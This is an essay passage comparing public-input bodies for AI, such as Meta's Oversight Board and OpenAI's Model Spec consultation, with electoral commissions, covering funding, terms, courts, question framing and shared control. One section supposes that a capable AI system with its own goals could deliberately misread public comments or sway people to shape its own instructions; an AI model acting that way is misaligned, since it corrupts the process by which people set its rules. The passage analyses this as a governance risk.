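Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. Under the bylaws, their terms renew automatically if they want to stay and have fulfilled their contracts, which gives them less reason to please anyone. Meta cannot have them removed for their decisions, because they can be dismissed only for breaching the code of conduct.

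Staggered terms protect an election commission because the government may be voted out before it has appointed a majority of its members. An AI developer doesn't face elections, so if staggered terms delayed its control of a public-input body by five years, it would probably still be around to take control afterward.

The delay could still be useful because it would give journalists time to notice and legislators time to respond. But AI developers release new models far more often than countries hold elections, so members on long terms would need good technical staff, or their instructions might soon be out of date.

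Terms also protect members only while there is money to pay them. Someone who joined the Oversight Board in January 2027 would have a term until the end of 2029, but Meta has committed funding only through 2028.

### Money and staff are routes of control: carries over

Meta announced $130 million for the Oversight Board's trust in 2019, and the board later announced another $150 million. Meta cannot take back either gift, but it decides whether to give more after reading the trust's reports on how well the board works.

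In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told the board's members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut its funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts, and it had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) adds that Meta had spent the previous year dismantling much of its moderation system and giving more of the work to AI and to users.

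In May Paolo Carozza, co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, welcomed new funding from the company, writing in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that it would secure the board's work through 2028. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta did not disclose the amount. According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028 while talks about the board's future continued.

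Other clients could make the board less dependent on Meta, and some AI companies have privately shown interest. But Meta has so far declined to let the board formalise such work, according to AInauten's summary of the Engadget article.

The promise not to take money back therefore protects only what Meta has already paid. An endowment would give stronger protection. Tolomia mentions an earlier pledge of at least $30 million a year. If investments earned 4% a year after inflation, a fund of $750 million could pay that amount indefinitely ($30 million divided by 0.04). The two gifts announced for the board's trust came to $280 million. A developer could pay for an endowment at the start, when it most wants the public's trust. But nobody could then easily cut off funding to a body that wasted the money or served its own members.

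A body can also depend on others for staff and equipment. Meta's employees prepare the history of each case for the Oversight Board, and Meta maintains the software through which members receive cases. Control of software matters because software can override the officials who have the legal power to decide, as the election commission's central software sometimes did in India's electoral roll dispute.

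CIP has avoided financial dependence on developers but still needs their cooperation. OpenAI hosted an event for CIP's Global Dialogues Challenge, where one OpenAI researcher moderated the discussion and another was a judge. This is ordinary collaboration and not evidence of bias, but an organisation that publicly embarrassed OpenAI might find it harder to get the company's attention for its next results.

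### Courts and the press must be able to correct the body: carries over in part

Judges in Kenya and Malawi could annul elections because they had legal authority over the commission and could inspect its records. No world court has authority over a consultation of humanity. A national court could enforce a contract or trust agreement that a developer had signed, and a legislature could create stronger duties. But ordinary participants might have no right to sue, and courts in two countries could give the same developer conflicting orders.

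The press can act across borders. News of Meta's additional funding came about eight weeks after Platformer's report on the Oversight Board. Publicity may have helped, although the two sides were already negotiating.

Reporters and researchers can correct a result only if they can examine the evidence. OpenAI published a dataset of participants' responses, so outsiders can reanalyse them and look for patterns the company missed. This is equivalent to publishing results from every polling station, and any public-input body could do the same.

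After an election, everyone can see who takes office. Checking whether an AI developer has obeyed an instruction is harder, because a model might follow it in most conversations but not all. If the model broke a rule once in every 1,000 relevant conversations, a tester who tried 1,000 of them would miss the problem 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Even after finding it, the tester might not know whether the developer had disregarded the instruction or had tried to train the model to follow it and failed.

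In most countries, an electoral commission does not depend on the loser to carry out the result, but a public-input body usually depends on the developer, which trains the model and may oppose the public's instructions. Independent testers would therefore need access to the model, as well as to the consultation's records, to check whether the developer followed those instructions.

### Insurance against losing power: fails

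A governing party may accept a neutral electoral commission because it could soon be in opposition, but an AI developer faces no regular election in which it might lose control of its models. If the developer is almost certain to keep that control, it will nearly always be better off with a public-input body biased in its favor than with a neutral one.

A partial exception is that a company's present leaders could lose control of it to investors, a buyer or a government, and might want rules that bind their successors. Such rules would resemble insurance, but for the leaders' intentions rather than the company. They would appeal mainly to leaders who distrust their likely successors.

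The other reason for accepting a neutral commission, fear of what angry opponents might do, applies better to developers because customers can leave, employees can resign and legislators can pass laws. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta launched the Oversight Board in response to several crises. An easing of that pressure could explain the later cuts, but ordinary cost-cutting could explain them equally well, since Platformer reports that Meta was looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure.

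If outside pressure is a developer's main motive, reformers should ask for binding promises and money while the pressure lasts, because a developer that feels secure again has little reason to offer either.

### Framing the questions matters more than counting the answers

Parties and candidates put themselves forward in an election, and the commission checks whether they qualify, whereas the organisers of a consultation usually write the options themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it received.

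OpenAI found that participants agreed with its Model Spec, as an AI model interpreted it, about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The choice of prompts could change such a figure even if participants' opinions stayed the same and every answer was counted correctly. Suppose people agree with a developer's rules on 90% of uncontroversial prompts and 40% of controversial ones. If 80 of 100 prompts are uncontroversial, overall agreement is 80%. If only 50 are, it falls to 65%.

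Increasing a random sample from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduces the margin of error from about three percentage points to about one, but the result would still be misleading if the organisers had left out the most important question. For example, a developer might ask the public which rules its chatbot should follow without asking whether it should release the chatbot at all.

Letting participants add their own proposals helps, as in the experiment by Anthropic and CIP. The organisers still have influence because they choose the general subject and decide which proposals are duplicates.

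Referendums are a better model than ordinary elections for a body that collects humanity's instructions to AI. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the government planned to ask whether the country should remain a member, with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission thought this wording might favour one side and recommended a choice between remaining and leaving, which Parliament adopted. A body collecting instructions to AI could likewise have an independent reviewer check its questions.

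The body could also test the wording of its questions by experiment. If critics and the developer each wrote a version of the same question, the body could give each version to 500 randomly chosen people. A difference of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the body could conclude that the wording had affected the answers. The experiment would not show which version was fairer, but it would be a reason not to treat either result as the public's settled view.

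### An AI system could influence its own instructions

OpenAI used AI at several stages of its exercise. GPT-4o wrote one of the four answers to each prompt, and another model ranked the answers according to the Model Spec. In the fully automated version, a model also looked for disagreements between the public and the Model Spec, proposed changes and tested whether the changes improved agreement.

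OpenAI says that the ranking model's earlier training probably affected how it interpreted the rules, and that the results can change with the model used. The researchers also tried having a person draft the changes. In one case, the person recognised that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. But people could not read every comment if millions took part.

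Small errors matter when they all favour one side. Suppose 510 people support a rule and 490 oppose it in written comments. If an AI system misreads 3% of the comments at random, about 15 people on each side end up in the wrong group, and the errors cancel out. If it misreads 3% of supporters' comments and none of their opponents', the count becomes 495 to 505 and the rule fails. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model could have learned the bias in training.

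A more capable AI system could do it deliberately if it had goals of its own and preferred some instructions to others. It could also influence people before the consultation began, since many of them use chatbots to learn about public questions. There is no evidence that this happened in OpenAI's exercise. Election commissions face a similar problem in countries where the government controls the news, but those governments do not usually also summarise each voter's opinion.

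Some precautions take little effort. Organisers could have people check a random sample of the AI system's summaries, and have another developer's model repeat the analysis, though models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. Organisers should also show participants the draft instructions and ask whether they reflect what the participants meant. OpenAI says it did not do this with its final proposals.

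### Could rival developers and governments play the part of parties?

One reply to these difficulties is that the companies and governments competing to build the most capable AI could share control of a public-input body and watch each other, as rival parties did on the electoral commissions of Central and Eastern Europe after 1989. If each could see the raw answers, a company that tried to distort the result would risk being exposed by its competitors.

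Sharing the cost would also make it harder for any one developer to defund the body. If five developers each paid a fifth, the departure of one would leave the body with 80% of its income. The protection would be weaker if contributions were proportional to revenue, because a developer that paid 60% could threaten the body much as Meta can threaten the Oversight Board.

FINRA, a private organisation funded by the US brokerage firms it regulates, writes and enforces rules for the industry. In an August 2026 podcast, Lawfare discussed the possibility that the White House would set up a similar regulator for AI. One guest, Vinh Nguyen, argued that the regulator would need more voices from outside the leading developers and governments.

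The main weakness of treating developers as rival parties is that they may have less reason to check one another. Political parties compete for offices that only one of them can win, so the loser has a strong reason to expose fraud. An instruction that applied equally to all developers might leave none of them worse off than its competitors. They could also all benefit from weak instructions, or from ones that would be expensive for new companies to follow. Rivalry would protect the public mainly where an instruction hurt some developers more than others, for example by restricting AI companions when only one company earned much from them.

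Governments would bring courts, public money and the power to punish. But some of them control their own election commissions and would be poor guardians of a global body. There is also no obvious way to divide votes among them. India and China together would have about 35% of the votes if these were allocated by population, while one vote per country would give Nauru, with about 12,000 people, as much say as India.

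One possible design would have nine seats: three for developers, three for governments and three for former participants chosen by lot. If every decision needed seven votes, two groups could not act without at least one vote from the third. However, any group that voted together could block any decision, so the rule for deadlocks would matter a great deal. If a deadlock let each developer write its own rules, the developers would have a strong incentive to block. They would have more reason to bargain if the last agreed instructions stayed in force and were stricter than they wanted.

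Developers could still leave such a body. A party that dislikes an election commission usually has to take part in its elections to win office, but a developer can sell AI without belonging to any public-input body. Governments could change that by requiring developers to take part before selling in their markets. Even a single country with enough customers could have some effect, if the developers' home governments did not protect them.
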